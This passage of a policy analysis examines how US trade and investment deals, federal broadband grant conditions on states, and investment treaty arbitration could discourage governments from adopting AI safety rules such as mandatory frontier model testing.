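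Reynolds thinks a testing law would threaten access, while the committee considers access fragile without one. Both are partly right. A law could require any company selling a frontier model in Britain to let the AI Security Institute test it first. But it would not help with a model like Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Britain would still depend on goodwill for access to such models, and the committee notes that most advanced developers are beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

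Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called the day before for developers to give independent researchers access before release, as happens in aviation and medicine. Metreweli also compared the institute's £80 million budget with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Metreweli was not necessarily calling for a British statute. The government wants to pursue independent verification internationally, through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham has left open the option of introducing protections before those talks finish.

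Reynolds's argument is also hard to reconcile with the companies' position. Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a US law requiring outside testing. A company that wants such a law at home is unlikely to leave Britain because of a similar one. It might object to running different tests for every country, but a British law that accepted American or European test results would largely address that objection.

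### Digital clauses in other American deals

In Britain's deal, American companies promised to invest in Britain. In most other American deals of 2025, the partner promised to invest in the United States and got lower tariffs in return. The EU, Japan and South Korea were therefore choosing between higher tariffs and a package in which digital rules were one item among many, rather than between attracting a data centre and keeping a safety rule.

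None of the texts in this table names an AI safety rule.

| Deal | Investment promised | Commitments on digital rules | AI safety rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, August 2025 | $600 billion in the US, from companies | No network usage fees, and work on "unjustified digital trade barriers" | High-risk duties delayed, frontier duties kept |
| Japan, September 2025 | $550 billion in the US | None in the investment memorandum | No binding frontier duties before or after |
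| UK, September 2025 | £31 billion in the UK, from companies | Talks on digital trade, through the linked trade deal | No frontier law, but new powers proposed in the cyber bill |
| South Korea, November 2025 | $350 billion in the US | No discrimination against US companies in platform rules or network fees | AI Basic Act started on time, without fines at first |

Network usage fees are charges that telecoms companies would like to collect from heavy users of their networks, such as Netflix. The EU gave up little by promising not to introduce them, because it had no such fees. European officials said the joint statement did not change the EU's digital laws. Trump soon threatened new tariffs over digital taxes and regulations anyway, and in November 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers that relaxing their digital rules would help them get lower tariffs on steel and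 aluminium.

Lutnick's offer is the clearest case of a government openly linking another industry's tariffs to European digital rules. It came five days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, so it can't have caused that proposal. It could have encouraged legislators to loosen the AI Act further during the negotiations that followed, but they made the proposal stricter in several places.

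Japan agreed to the harshest financial terms. The American president chooses the projects, and if Japan declines to pay for one, the United States can raise its tariffs again. Yet the investment memorandum contains no demands on AI regulation, and Japan had few AI rules for the United States to object to. Its AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, months before the memorandum, promotes research, relies on companies to cooperate, and sets no penalties.

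South Korea is a better test because it had a binding AI law due to take effect. The government promised not to discriminate against American companies through online platform regulation. The AI Basic Act could easily have been added to that promise, but it was not, and it came into force in January 2026 as planned. The decision not to fine companies in the first year counts as weakening, but Korean companies had asked for more time, and the government had been planning the grace period before the two countries published the terms of their deal. Days after the law took effect, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods back to 25 percent, complaining that the National Assembly had not yet approved the investment deal.

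Japan and South Korea also signed technology prosperity deals in October 2025. Like Britain's, the deals combine cooperation between national AI testing institutes with references to "pro-innovation" policy. That phrase is vague enough that a Korean official could cite it to argue for weakening the AI Basic Act, or to defend the Act on the grounds that clear safety rules help companies innovate.

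A more specific clause, on technology and source code, could matter more. The trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over either one as a condition of doing business there. Such clauses protect trade secrets and were common long before the AI boom. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has one that also covers algorithms, but it lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation.

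A rule that every frontier model must be tested before release is not a specific investigation. If testers only send questions to a model and study its answers, the rule probably doesn't conflict with such a clause. If they need the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its training code, a developer could argue that it does. The result would depend on the clause's exact wording and exceptions. Britain has promised to negotiate "ambitious" digital trade provisions with the United States, so a clause written to protect software companies could limit the AI Security Institute. A British negotiator could avoid this by adding an exception for safety testing.

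### Deals that demand tighter rules

The United States has also made AI deals depend on stricter rules, most clearly in the Gulf. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. American officials worried that G42's links with China would let Chinese companies use advanced American chips. G42 accepted more controls in return for money and technology. Before the investment it agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and the two companies signed a security agreement that they had developed with the American and Emirati governments.

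The Trump administration expanded the model. In May 2025 it announced a plan for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to align its national security rules with American ones to keep chips and other technology from leaking to third countries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced processors, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

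These conditions are only partly AI safety rules. Physical security and checks on customers make it harder for a hostile group to steal a powerful model or rent the computing power to train one. But the conditions don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or to tell the public about an accident. Outsiders also can't judge how strict the conditions are, because the governments have published few of the terms.

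The deals also involved looser rules on the American side. In the week of Trump's Gulf visit, the Commerce Department said it would scrap a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries and set security standards for large data centres abroad. That rule would have applied to more than a hundred countries, whereas the Gulf conditions apply to a few buyers. Whether security improved overall depends on how well the United States enforces its individual deals.

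The EU's agreement with the United States has a similar provision. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said it would try to make the exports easier once the requirements were in place. So the only part of the agreement that directly addresses AI points towards tighter rules.

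The Gulf buyers accepted the conditions because they had few other suppliers for the chips, so q was high. The United States asked for security conditions because it feared Chinese access. If it had feared British or European testing rules as much, it could have used the same bargaining power against those rules, and the design of these deals would not have prevented it.

A host country can also make demands of investors. A proposed British covenant would impose duties on data centre developers, which is close to the older kind of conditionality, in which the state sets the terms. These duties would not be AI safety rules unless they covered matters such as the security of the models inside. Developers could avoid them by building in another country, because the duties would apply to the site. If developers accept the covenant and still build in Britain, they will find it harder to argue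 that a lighter duty on their models would drive them away.

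## US federal money withheld from states that regulate AI

In the Gulf deals, the United States used its control of AI chips to make foreign buyers tighten their security, but the Trump administration has used federal money to discourage American states from regulating AI. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. Under an executive order of December 2025, a state with "onerous" AI laws would lose its claim to part of that money. The grants are public and have little to do with AI, but no private investor or foreign government has stated a condition on AI law so explicitly.

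### The ten-year halt

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate was using a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill if every provision affects federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband grants from the BEAD program. A later draft applied the condition to states that took a share of $500 million in new funding, though opponents argued that it also endangered the older grants.

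Republican negotiators then offered to shorten the halt to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt from the bill. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost.

Republicans looked for another bill that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed to get the idea into the annual defence bill. Trump signed the executive order on 11 December.

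### What the order threatens

A president can't abolish state laws by executive order, so Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and to declare states with those laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds. States had planned to spend this money, which is left over after they have paid to build their networks, on things like digital skills courses and devices for people who can't afford them.

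The leftover pool is unusually large because the administration restructured BEAD in June 2025. It cancelled the final plans it had already approved and made states run new tenders open to satellite and wireless companies, which are often cheaper than fibre companies. *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) reports that this left more than $21 billion, about half the programme's funding. Trump also told every federal agency to look for other grants it could withhold, which could put much more money at risk.

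The order criticises only one state law by name, Colorado's AI Act. A leaked draft had also criticised California's SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic AI risk as speculation, but the final version dropped both passages. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, concluded in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that Commerce would still probably target SB 53, though this was no longer virtually certain.

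### How much a state could lose

McGrail estimates that the most exposed states would lose 2 to 3 percent of one year's spending. West Virginia could lose roughly $570 million, about 2.8 percent of a $20.4 billion budget. California was allocated $1.86 billion and has accepted $1.42 billion for building networks. The remaining $440 million or so is around 0.1 percent of the state's annual budget, so West Virginia's potential loss is some twenty times larger relative to its budget. Bullock quotes two conservative commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who predicted that small rural states would need the money while California and New York could afford to go without it.

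In the decision rule above, V is easier to estimate for a BEAD grant than for a data centre. The state gets the cash directly, and Congress has already set the amount aside, so most of it is additional. The uncertain part is q, which here means how much a new law raises the chance that Commerce withholds the money.

Even a small chance of losing federal money can be enough to stop a modest bill. Louisiana planned to spend roughly $500 million of its $1.36 billion in federal broadband money on networks, which leaves more than $800 million. If legislators think a bill is worth $4 million to the state, they should drop it if they see a 1-in-200 chance of losing that remainder. A frontier safety law worth $50 million to the state would still be worth passing until the chance reached about 1 in 16. The condition is therefore more likely to deter small, useful laws than laws that officials think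 will prevent a disaster.

### The constitutional limits

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. A condition on a federal grant has to serve the general welfare, state its terms clearly, relate to the grant's purpose, and not require anything unconstitutional. The financial pressure on states also can't be so great that it becomes compulsion.

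The Court first struck down a condition as coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had threatened to withdraw all federal funding for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, from states that refused to expand it. A typical state risked losing more than 10 percent of its budget, whereas South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1 percent. The BEAD condition falls between the two. McGrail thinks the courts would accept it, since even West Virginia would lose far less than 10 percent, and only once.

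Relatedness is a closer question. The administration argues that AI applications create demand for fast networks, so state laws that burden AI make the networks less valuable. A commentator quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* expected the administration's explanation of this link to be the most interesting legal question. McGrail objects that the argument has no natural limit, because the government could also use it to punish states for regulating cryptocurrency, which runs on fast networks too.

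The administration's case is weakest on clarity. Congress set the conditions in *Dole* and *NFIB*, but the BEAD statute never mentions AI. The administration relies on general phrases, such as a requirement that states use the money "in the public interest". McGrail answers that this phrase refers to what a state buys with the money, not to its other laws. Congress also fixed each state's share by formula and ordered the agency to redistribute unused money by the same formula, which would make little sense if officials could withhold money from any state whose policies they disliked.

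McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, but this reading of the statute seems right. States could still find it difficult to win in court. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies and told the court to uphold them unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would have to persuade a judge that a decision outside the agency's powers doesn't get this protection.

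The constitutional test is also a poor guide to whether a threat will work. A state that would lose 2 percent of its budget is legally free to refuse, but few legislators want to explain the loss to rural voters.

### What Washington did in 2026

On 9 January, the Justice Department set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The Commerce Department published neither the list nor the BEAD notice by its 11 March deadline, as Faegre Drinker (2026) confirmed.

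In June, Arielle Roth, who heads the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, told a House subcommittee that it had made "no final decision" on the notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who wants to repeal the order, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". By late September, the Commerce Department had not published the notice or any guidance on how states could spend the leftover money. Senators from both parties were asking for the guidance because the delay also held up money for states with no AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

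Without a notice, states had no decision to challenge, so the courts had not tested the condition. The delay may have made the threat more effective, because a published list would have told most states that their laws were safe and given the listed states something to sue over. But the administration probably didn't delay on purpose, since it also missed its deadlines for ordinary spending guidance.

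Congress also worked on overriding state laws directly, which needs no grant condition. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed a three-year override (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft in September would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). States that lost their laws under the Senate draft would get federal protection, which the BEAD condition doesn't offer. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is possible.

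California's dispute over a different BEAD condition suggests what might happen if Commerce finally issued the notice. To get its $1.42 billion, California had to accept that it could not enforce its internet regulations for 14 years, Dayen (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. Those regulations include its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. California took the money and said it would stand by the law anyway, Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. This did not sway the federal agency, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). A state willing to risk a lawsuit can try to keep both the money and the law, at least for a while.

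### What the states did

Louisiana provides the clearest evidence that the condition worked. In spring 2026, legislators there withdrew three AI bills after hearing that the administration opposed them and might withhold BEAD money (*Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Jay Luneau, a Democratic senator, withdrew a bill on how insurers use AI and said, "We stand to lose a lot of money". Vincent Cox, a Republican representative, withdrew one bill to protect musicians from AI imitations and another to make employers disclose when they automate work. Cox liked both bills but said rural parishes needed broadband.

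Politicians rarely say so plainly that money is their reason. Cox might also have been deferring to a Republican president and governor, and it is more comfortable to cite broadband funding than to admit that. Such deference can't explain Luneau's decision. But none of the three bills dealt with frontier models, and only the insurance bill comes close to being an AI safety rule.

Some Missouri legislators hesitated over an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Axios reported in February 2026 that the White House had told Utah's senators it opposed a frontier safety bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans. The bill died when the session ended in March. Utah is Republican and fairly rural, so legislators had both political and financial reasons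 to listen to the White House.

| State | Rule | Outcome | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Insurers' use of AI, imitation of musicians, disclosure of automation | Withdrawn | BEAD money |
| Missouri | AI bill | Some legislators hesitated | BEAD money |
| Utah | Safety plans for frontier models | Died in session | White House opposition |
| Colorado | Duties to prevent discrimination by AI | Delayed, then replaced by a narrower law | Cost and difficulty of compliance |
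| New York | Safety plans and incident reports for frontier models | Signed about a week after the order | Brought closer to California's law |
| Illinois | Safety plans and independent audits for frontier models | Passed by the legislature | Sponsor dismissed the threat |

The Illinois bill goes further than California's law because it requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. It passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, responded to Trump's threat by saying, "we're pretty independent", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

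The available counts cover all kinds of AI legislation. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted around 100 AI measures in 2025. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. But the 2026 bills were narrower than earlier ones and often dealt with a single problem, such as chatbots that talk to children. States had begun to narrow their bills before the order, partly because governors had vetoed broader ones.

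### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. These systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies also had to assess the systems' effects and tell people when the company was using one. Like the EU's high-risk duties, the act dealt with how companies use AI rather than with frontier models.

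Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI law with open reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on changes, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. The Senate had already rejected the proposed federal halt by then, and Trump's order was still more than three months away, so fear of losing BEAD money under the order can't explain the delay.

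In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's act, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, with the new start date weeks away, Colorado replaced the act with a law that drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. The new law keeps requirements to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and give them a chance for human review. It takes effect in January 2027.

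Colorado therefore delayed and diluted the act, as the administration wanted. But Polis had been asking for changes since 2024, businesses had lobbied for them throughout, and the public argument was mostly about cost and workability. Colorado's entire BEAD allocation was about $827 million, less than 2 percent of the state's annual budget, and only part of that was at risk. The order and the lawsuit may have weakened the act's remaining defenders, but Colorado would probably have narrowed it anyway.

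### Other pressures on the states

AI companies and their investors were also spending heavily on elections. In August 2025 the group Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

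A state legislator who had watched the campaign against Bores might have dropped a bill without thinking about broadband. Legislators are also more willing to tell a reporter that they are protecting rural internet access than to admit they fear a campaign donor, so public statements probably overstate the influence of BEAD money relative to campaign spending. Campaign groups can spend in any state, but the threat of losing BEAD money is much greater for poor rural states. A statistical comparison could therefore help separate the two influences by testing whether those states drop AI bills more often.

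The threat of federal lawsuits applies to rich and poor states alike. Bullock thinks most such lawsuits would fail, because the Supreme Court ruled in a 2023 case about pork that a state law generally doesn't violate the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce unless it discriminates against businesses from other states. State AI laws usually treat local and outside companies the same. But a small state may not want to pay for years of litigation even if it expects to win. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state itself or withhold money, according to ABC News, so xAI's case was the main test.

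Public opposition to data centres weakens investment conditions. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and Capital B reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes lower the political value of a data centre, which is part of V. A governor who expects voters to resent a data centre has less reason to give up a safety law to get one.

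The votes came too late to affect the 2026 legislative sessions, and they don't make broadband any less popular. In 2027, legislators may therefore worry less when a company threatens to build its data centre in another state, but the threat to withhold a rural state's federal broadband money will be as strong as before.

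## How an investment treaty claim could reach an AI safety rule

A foreign company that has already invested in a country can use an investment treaty to claim compensation for a later rule. The government may then have to pay the company, whereas a state that loses its broadband grant only goes without money it had expected. There is no public record of such a claim over an AI safety rule, but lawyers have begun to work out what one might look like, and governments already face claims over other technology.

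### From a new rule to an award

Suppose a foreign AI company has built a campus, and the host country then requires independent testing of frontier models before release. The company wants compensation for the cost.

To bring a claim, a company first needs an investment treaty between the host country and its home country. It can plan for this by owning its campus through a subsidiary in a country that has a suitable treaty with the host. If it reorganises only after it can foresee the dispute, the arbitrators may refuse to hear the claim, as they did when Philip Morris sued Australia.

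A claim also needs an investment on the host's territory. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, a study from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Cooley, explain that the investor must usually have contributed money or assets, taken a risk and committed itself for some time. At the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration centre, tribunals may also ask whether the investment contributed to the host's economy.

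An AI campus would easily count as an investment, but subscriptions sold over the internet might not. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian drug maker had prepared its products to meet American rules, but the tribunal treated this as cross-border trade rather than investment. A developer without an office or server in a country may therefore have no claim there, and it may gain one by building a data centre. It would still have to show that the safety rule harmed its local business.

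Almost any government act can lead to a claim, including a provincial law or a city's decision. The company has to argue that the act broke one of the several promises in the treaty.

- **Expropriation.** A state may not seize an investment, or destroy nearly all its value, without paying. A testing rule would hardly ever go that far, though a permanent ban on a company's only product might.
- **Fair and equitable treatment.** This vague standard covers arbitrary or opaque decisions and broken assurances. Investors invoke it more than any other.
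- **Discrimination.** A state may not treat foreign investors worse than local ones in similar circumstances. A safety law with a computing threshold that happened to catch every foreign developer and spare the national one would invite this complaint.
- **Forced technology transfer.** Some recent agreements ban states from demanding a company's technology as a condition of doing business. Lightfoot and colleagues think a state might break such a ban if it approved an AI system only after seeing the underlying algorithm or model.

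The ban on forced technology transfer comes closest to covering a testing law. It resembles the source-code clauses in American trade deals. Usually only a government can enforce those clauses, but an investment treaty may let the company sue. However, most bilateral investment treaties have no such ban.

The company next sends a notice of dispute, which normally starts several months of talks. A government could quietly soften its rule at this point, and outsiders might never learn why. Uber sent Colombia a notice in December 2019, after an order to stop its ride-hailing service. A few months later a Colombian appeals court revoked the order, and Uber never registered a claim. The timing suggests the notice may have influenced the outcome, but the court may simply have disagreed with the order.

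If the talks fail, the case goes to arbitration. If the investor wins, the state can still keep its rule, but it usually has to pay the investor the value of the future earnings it has lost. If the state doesn't pay, the investor can enforce the award in other countries' courts.

### The expected cost of keeping a rule

A government facing a claim can estimate what the rule will cost it as p × D + C, where p is the chance that it loses, D is the damages it would then pay, and C is its legal costs, which it mostly bears even if it wins. If the company might not sue, the government must multiply the whole sum by the chance that it does.

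An earlier study by the same British institute, published with the law firm Allen & Overy in 2021, found that a state's legal costs averaged about $4.7 million, plus a share of roughly $1 million in tribunal costs. €5 million is therefore a reasonable value for C. Damages vary far more. In June 2026 ICSID published an award ordering Ukraine to pay two Dutch investors $71 million (around €60 million) for renationalising their shares in aluminium assets, according to *Dutch Investors Win $71M In Aluminum Action Against Ukraine* (Mealey's, 2026). Huawei reportedly wants more than $625 million (around €550 million) from Sweden.

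The table applies these amounts to the testing rule from the earlier example, whose extra protection was worth €50 million.

| | Damages of €60 million | Damages of €550 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if p is 10% | €11 million | €60 million |
| Cost if p is 30% | €23 million | €170 million |
| Value of p at which the rule stops being worth keeping | 75% | 8% |

The government should keep the rule when facing almost any claim of Ukrainian size. If the claim is the size of Huawei's, a 1-in-10 chance of losing is enough to make it drop the rule. According to United Nations figures, investors have won somewhat more than a quarter of concluded cases. That share is a poor guide to the chance of losing a case over a testing rule, because many of the cases concerned seizures and broken contracts.

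D shouldn't be the amount claimed either, because investors often get far less than they ask for, or nothing. In January 2026, ICSID published an award rejecting a German investor's €90 million claim against China, according to Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor’s 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026). A testing rule that costs a company €10 million a year for ten years causes a loss worth about €67 million today, at a discount rate of 8 percent. Blocking a major release could cost the company several times that. Treaty claims are therefore a greater threat to licensing and to powers to block a model than to incident reporting.

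A company with one campus and plans for another can combine a treaty claim with a threat to build the second one elsewhere. The government then weakens its rule when q × V + p × D + C exceeds B. In the original example, the threat to leave worked if officials put q above 0.25. With an €11 million claim added, it works if they put q above about 0.2. Only a company that has already invested can do this, so a treaty gives it some bargaining power after it has spent its money, when Vernon expected most of that power to be gone.

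### When treaties lead to too little regulation

Officials may be right to consider the cost of a claim, because without a treaty they might ignore real losses to foreigners.

Horn and Tangerås (2021), in *Economics of International Investment Agreements*, model this problem. A foreign company invests before anyone knows how harmful its plant will be, and it ignores that harm when it decides to invest. The host country then learns the size of the harm and decides whether to shut the plant, without considering the company's profits.

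Suppose the plant earns its owner €100 million and does the host country €60 million of net harm. Without a treaty, the host shuts it, although the two countries together would be €40 million better off with it open. If the host must compensate the owner in full, it would rather suffer €60 million of harm than pay €100 million, so the plant stays open. If the harm is instead €150 million, the host pays the €100 million and shuts the plant, which is again the better outcome for the two countries together.

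Horn and Tangerås call the lost regulation in the €60 million case "domestic regulatory chill", and find that any agreement they model will cause some. They distinguish it from "joint" chill, where a plant stays open although closing it would benefit the two countries overall. A well-designed treaty avoids joint chill in their model because compensation never exceeds the owner's lost profit. The best treaties in the model also include a carve-out, under which the state pays nothing if the harm is severe enough.

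The result is fragile in two ways that matter for AI. First, the model's main version leaves out legal costs. If the host must pay €105 million to close the plant once those costs are included, it may keep the plant open even if the harm is €102 million. This distortion is small for large projects, but it could determine whether a cheap, useful rule survives. Second, and more seriously, the harm may reach other countries.

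*Investment Treaty Reform when Regulatory Chill Causes Global Warming* (Horn, 2022) examines that case for greenhouse gas emissions. If the plant does €80 million of harm at home and €50 million abroad, the two countries would together gain from closing it. But the host compares only its own €80 million of harm with the €100 million it would have to pay, so it leaves the plant open. Horn calls this a stranded investment.

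Frontier AI resembles the climate case. In the earlier example, the government counted only €20 million of the testing rule's €50 million benefit, because the rest went to another country. A claim with an expected cost of €23 million exceeds that €20 million, so the government drops the rule even though its total benefit is €50 million. The analogy is imperfect, because Horn's host country shuts the plant completely, while a tested model can still go on sale and the damages would be smaller.

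Horn (2023), in *Investment Treaty Reforms to Prevent Developing Country Regulatory Chill*, compares ways to reform such treaties and concludes that a larger carve-out has the best potential. A larger carve-out lets the host regulate without paying compensation, and a big enough cut in compensation makes it worthwhile to regulate and pay, but the investor's home country may reject both. Letting only governments bring claims is easier to agree on but less effective, because the home government may still sue. A state can also leave the treaty, but "sunset" clauses often protect existing investments for years afterwards. In Horn's model, shortening that period can lead the host to postpone regulating until the protection expires.

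### When a government promises light regulation

An investor's claim is stronger if the state gave it specific assurances. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectations, the state may owe compensation if the investor reasonably relied on those assurances and the state then broke them.

Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, suggests that the doctrine of legitimate expectations might reach much further. A company that invested where no AI law existed planned its business around that absence, so strict new duties could frustrate its expectations. Eftekhar, a legal adviser at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, cites *Electrabel v. Hungary*, in which the tribunal called protecting legitimate expectations the most important function of the fair and equitable treatment standard, but Hungary won that case. Lightfoot and colleagues note that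 tribunals don't let investors expect the law to stay entirely the same, and anyone who invests in AI in 2026 knows that governments are discussing how to regulate it. A claim based only on the earlier lack of a law would probably fail.

The company would have a stronger claim if a minister had written to it, "We will not require model testing for ten years." A company that makes its campus conditional on lighter rules will want the government's answer in writing, and that written answer is the evidence it would need in a later claim.

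The company may ask for more than a letter, such as a stability agreement with stabilisation clauses that protect it from changes in the law. Some of these clauses exempt the investor from new rules, while others let the rules apply but require the state to make up the investor's losses. Many treaties also contain an "umbrella clause", in which states promise to honour their commitments to investors. This can allow an investor to bring a treaty claim over a broken contract.

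In the example with €60 million of damages, suppose the promise raises p, the probability that the government must pay them, from 10 to 80 percent. The expected cost of the testing rule then rises from €11 million to €53 million, more than the rule is worth to the government, even though the company's losses and the danger from untested models have not changed.

None of the published AI deals between governments contains a promise of this kind to a company, but contracts for individual data centres are often confidential. General legislation is a less certain basis for a claim. The EU's Omnibus gave companies more time to meet the high-risk duties, but it made no promise to any particular investor. But investors won many cases against Spain after it withdrew renewable energy subsidies set out in general legislation, so governments can't be sure that only promises to particular investors count.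 A government could protect itself by stating in every data-centre contract that the company must follow later safety laws at its own expense.

### Which AI companies have treaty cover

American companies develop most of the leading models, but they have weak treaty protection where safety rules are strictest. The United States has no treaty that would let its investors bring investment treaty claims against Britain, France, Germany or Japan. It has older treaties with Poland, Romania and several other EU members in central and eastern Europe. An American company with a data centre in Poland might therefore be able to challenge how Poland applied the AI Act, but a company with a data centre in France could not bring the same claim against France.

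American politicians of both parties have turned against investment treaty claims. Robert Lighthizer, Trump's first trade representative, told Congress in 2018 that fear of investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) had blocked sensible regulation, and Joe Biden opposed the system in 2020. The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020 ended such claims between the United States and Canada and restricted them with Mexico. The second Trump administration has preferred to threaten tariffs, which are faster and don't need a tribunal's approval.

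Other countries have also left investor claims out of recent agreements, as Britain did with the EU and Japan. These agreements don't fit the model in *Investor-State vs. State-State Dispute Settlement* (Horn and Tangerås, 2018), in which countries that negotiate both the level of protection and the means of enforcing it always allow investor claims. Governments evidently care about something the model omits, possibly public opinion.

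South Korea is the country most exposed to claims by American developers. It has a binding AI law, the AI Basic Act, and its free trade agreement with the United States lets investors sue the government. Investors in Coupang, an American online retailer, have already threatened South Korea with a claim under that agreement over its response to a data breach. But the agreement ties fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law, which makes a breach harder for investors to prove. Fines under the AI Basic Act are also capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), so a company would struggle to show large losses.

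Chinese developers have wider treaty protection in Europe than American developers, because China has investment treaties with Britain and nearly every EU country. But many of the older Chinese treaties allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation for expropriation. A company might avoid this limit by using a most-favoured-nation clause, in which a state promises investors treatment as good as it gives investors from any other country. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different?*, the Swedish Supreme Court held in June 2026 that such a clause can import arbitration rights from another treaty. Tribunals remain divided on this. A Chinese company that only offers its chatbot online would still have to show that it had an investment.

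EU companies can't use investment treaties against other member states in the same way. EU law bars investors in one member state from taking another to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment treaty for the energy sector. The Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* involved four EU investors and a Swiss one that had sued Poland together. The court let the award stand only for the Swiss investor. An American developer therefore can't rely on an Irish subsidiary to sue France.

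Investors who finance data centres may have better treaty protection than the AI developers who use them. Britain and France both have investment treaties with the United Arab Emirates from the early 1990s, and shareholders can often claim for the loss in value of their shares. An Abu Dhabi fund that owned part of a British data centre might therefore have a claim over an AI testing law even if the American company using the site had none.

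### Security and public-welfare exceptions

Under the police powers doctrine, a state that regulates in good faith, follows a fair procedure and does not discriminate normally does not violate an investment treaty, even if an investor loses money. Lightfoot and colleagues think this doctrine would defeat most claims over rules that address untested risks from AI, particularly risks to people's lives or national security. They expect tribunals to focus more on whether the rule was proportionate and how the state adopted it than on whether it was wise.

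The same paper predicts that technology claims will increase, and calls hasty, narrowly targeted AI rules "fertile ground" for them. Two of its three authors work for Cooley, which could earn fees from such claims, so the prediction deserves some caution. The paper's advice on how to make a rule less vulnerable is more useful. A legislature that publishes its evidence, consults foreign developers, phases in the duties and applies them to local companies too gives a claimant few grounds to challenge the rule.

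Many treaties also contain explicit exceptions. The EU's agreement with Canada reaffirms each side's right to regulate for aims such as "public health, safety, the environment or public morals", which would plainly cover testing an AI system for dangerous abilities. Older treaties often lack such a clause. McLaughlin (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, argues that existing exceptions are too narrow for the concerns behind AI rules, which include privacy and fairness as well as safety. A rule against catastrophic misuse is easier to fit under a security exception than one against biased hiring software.

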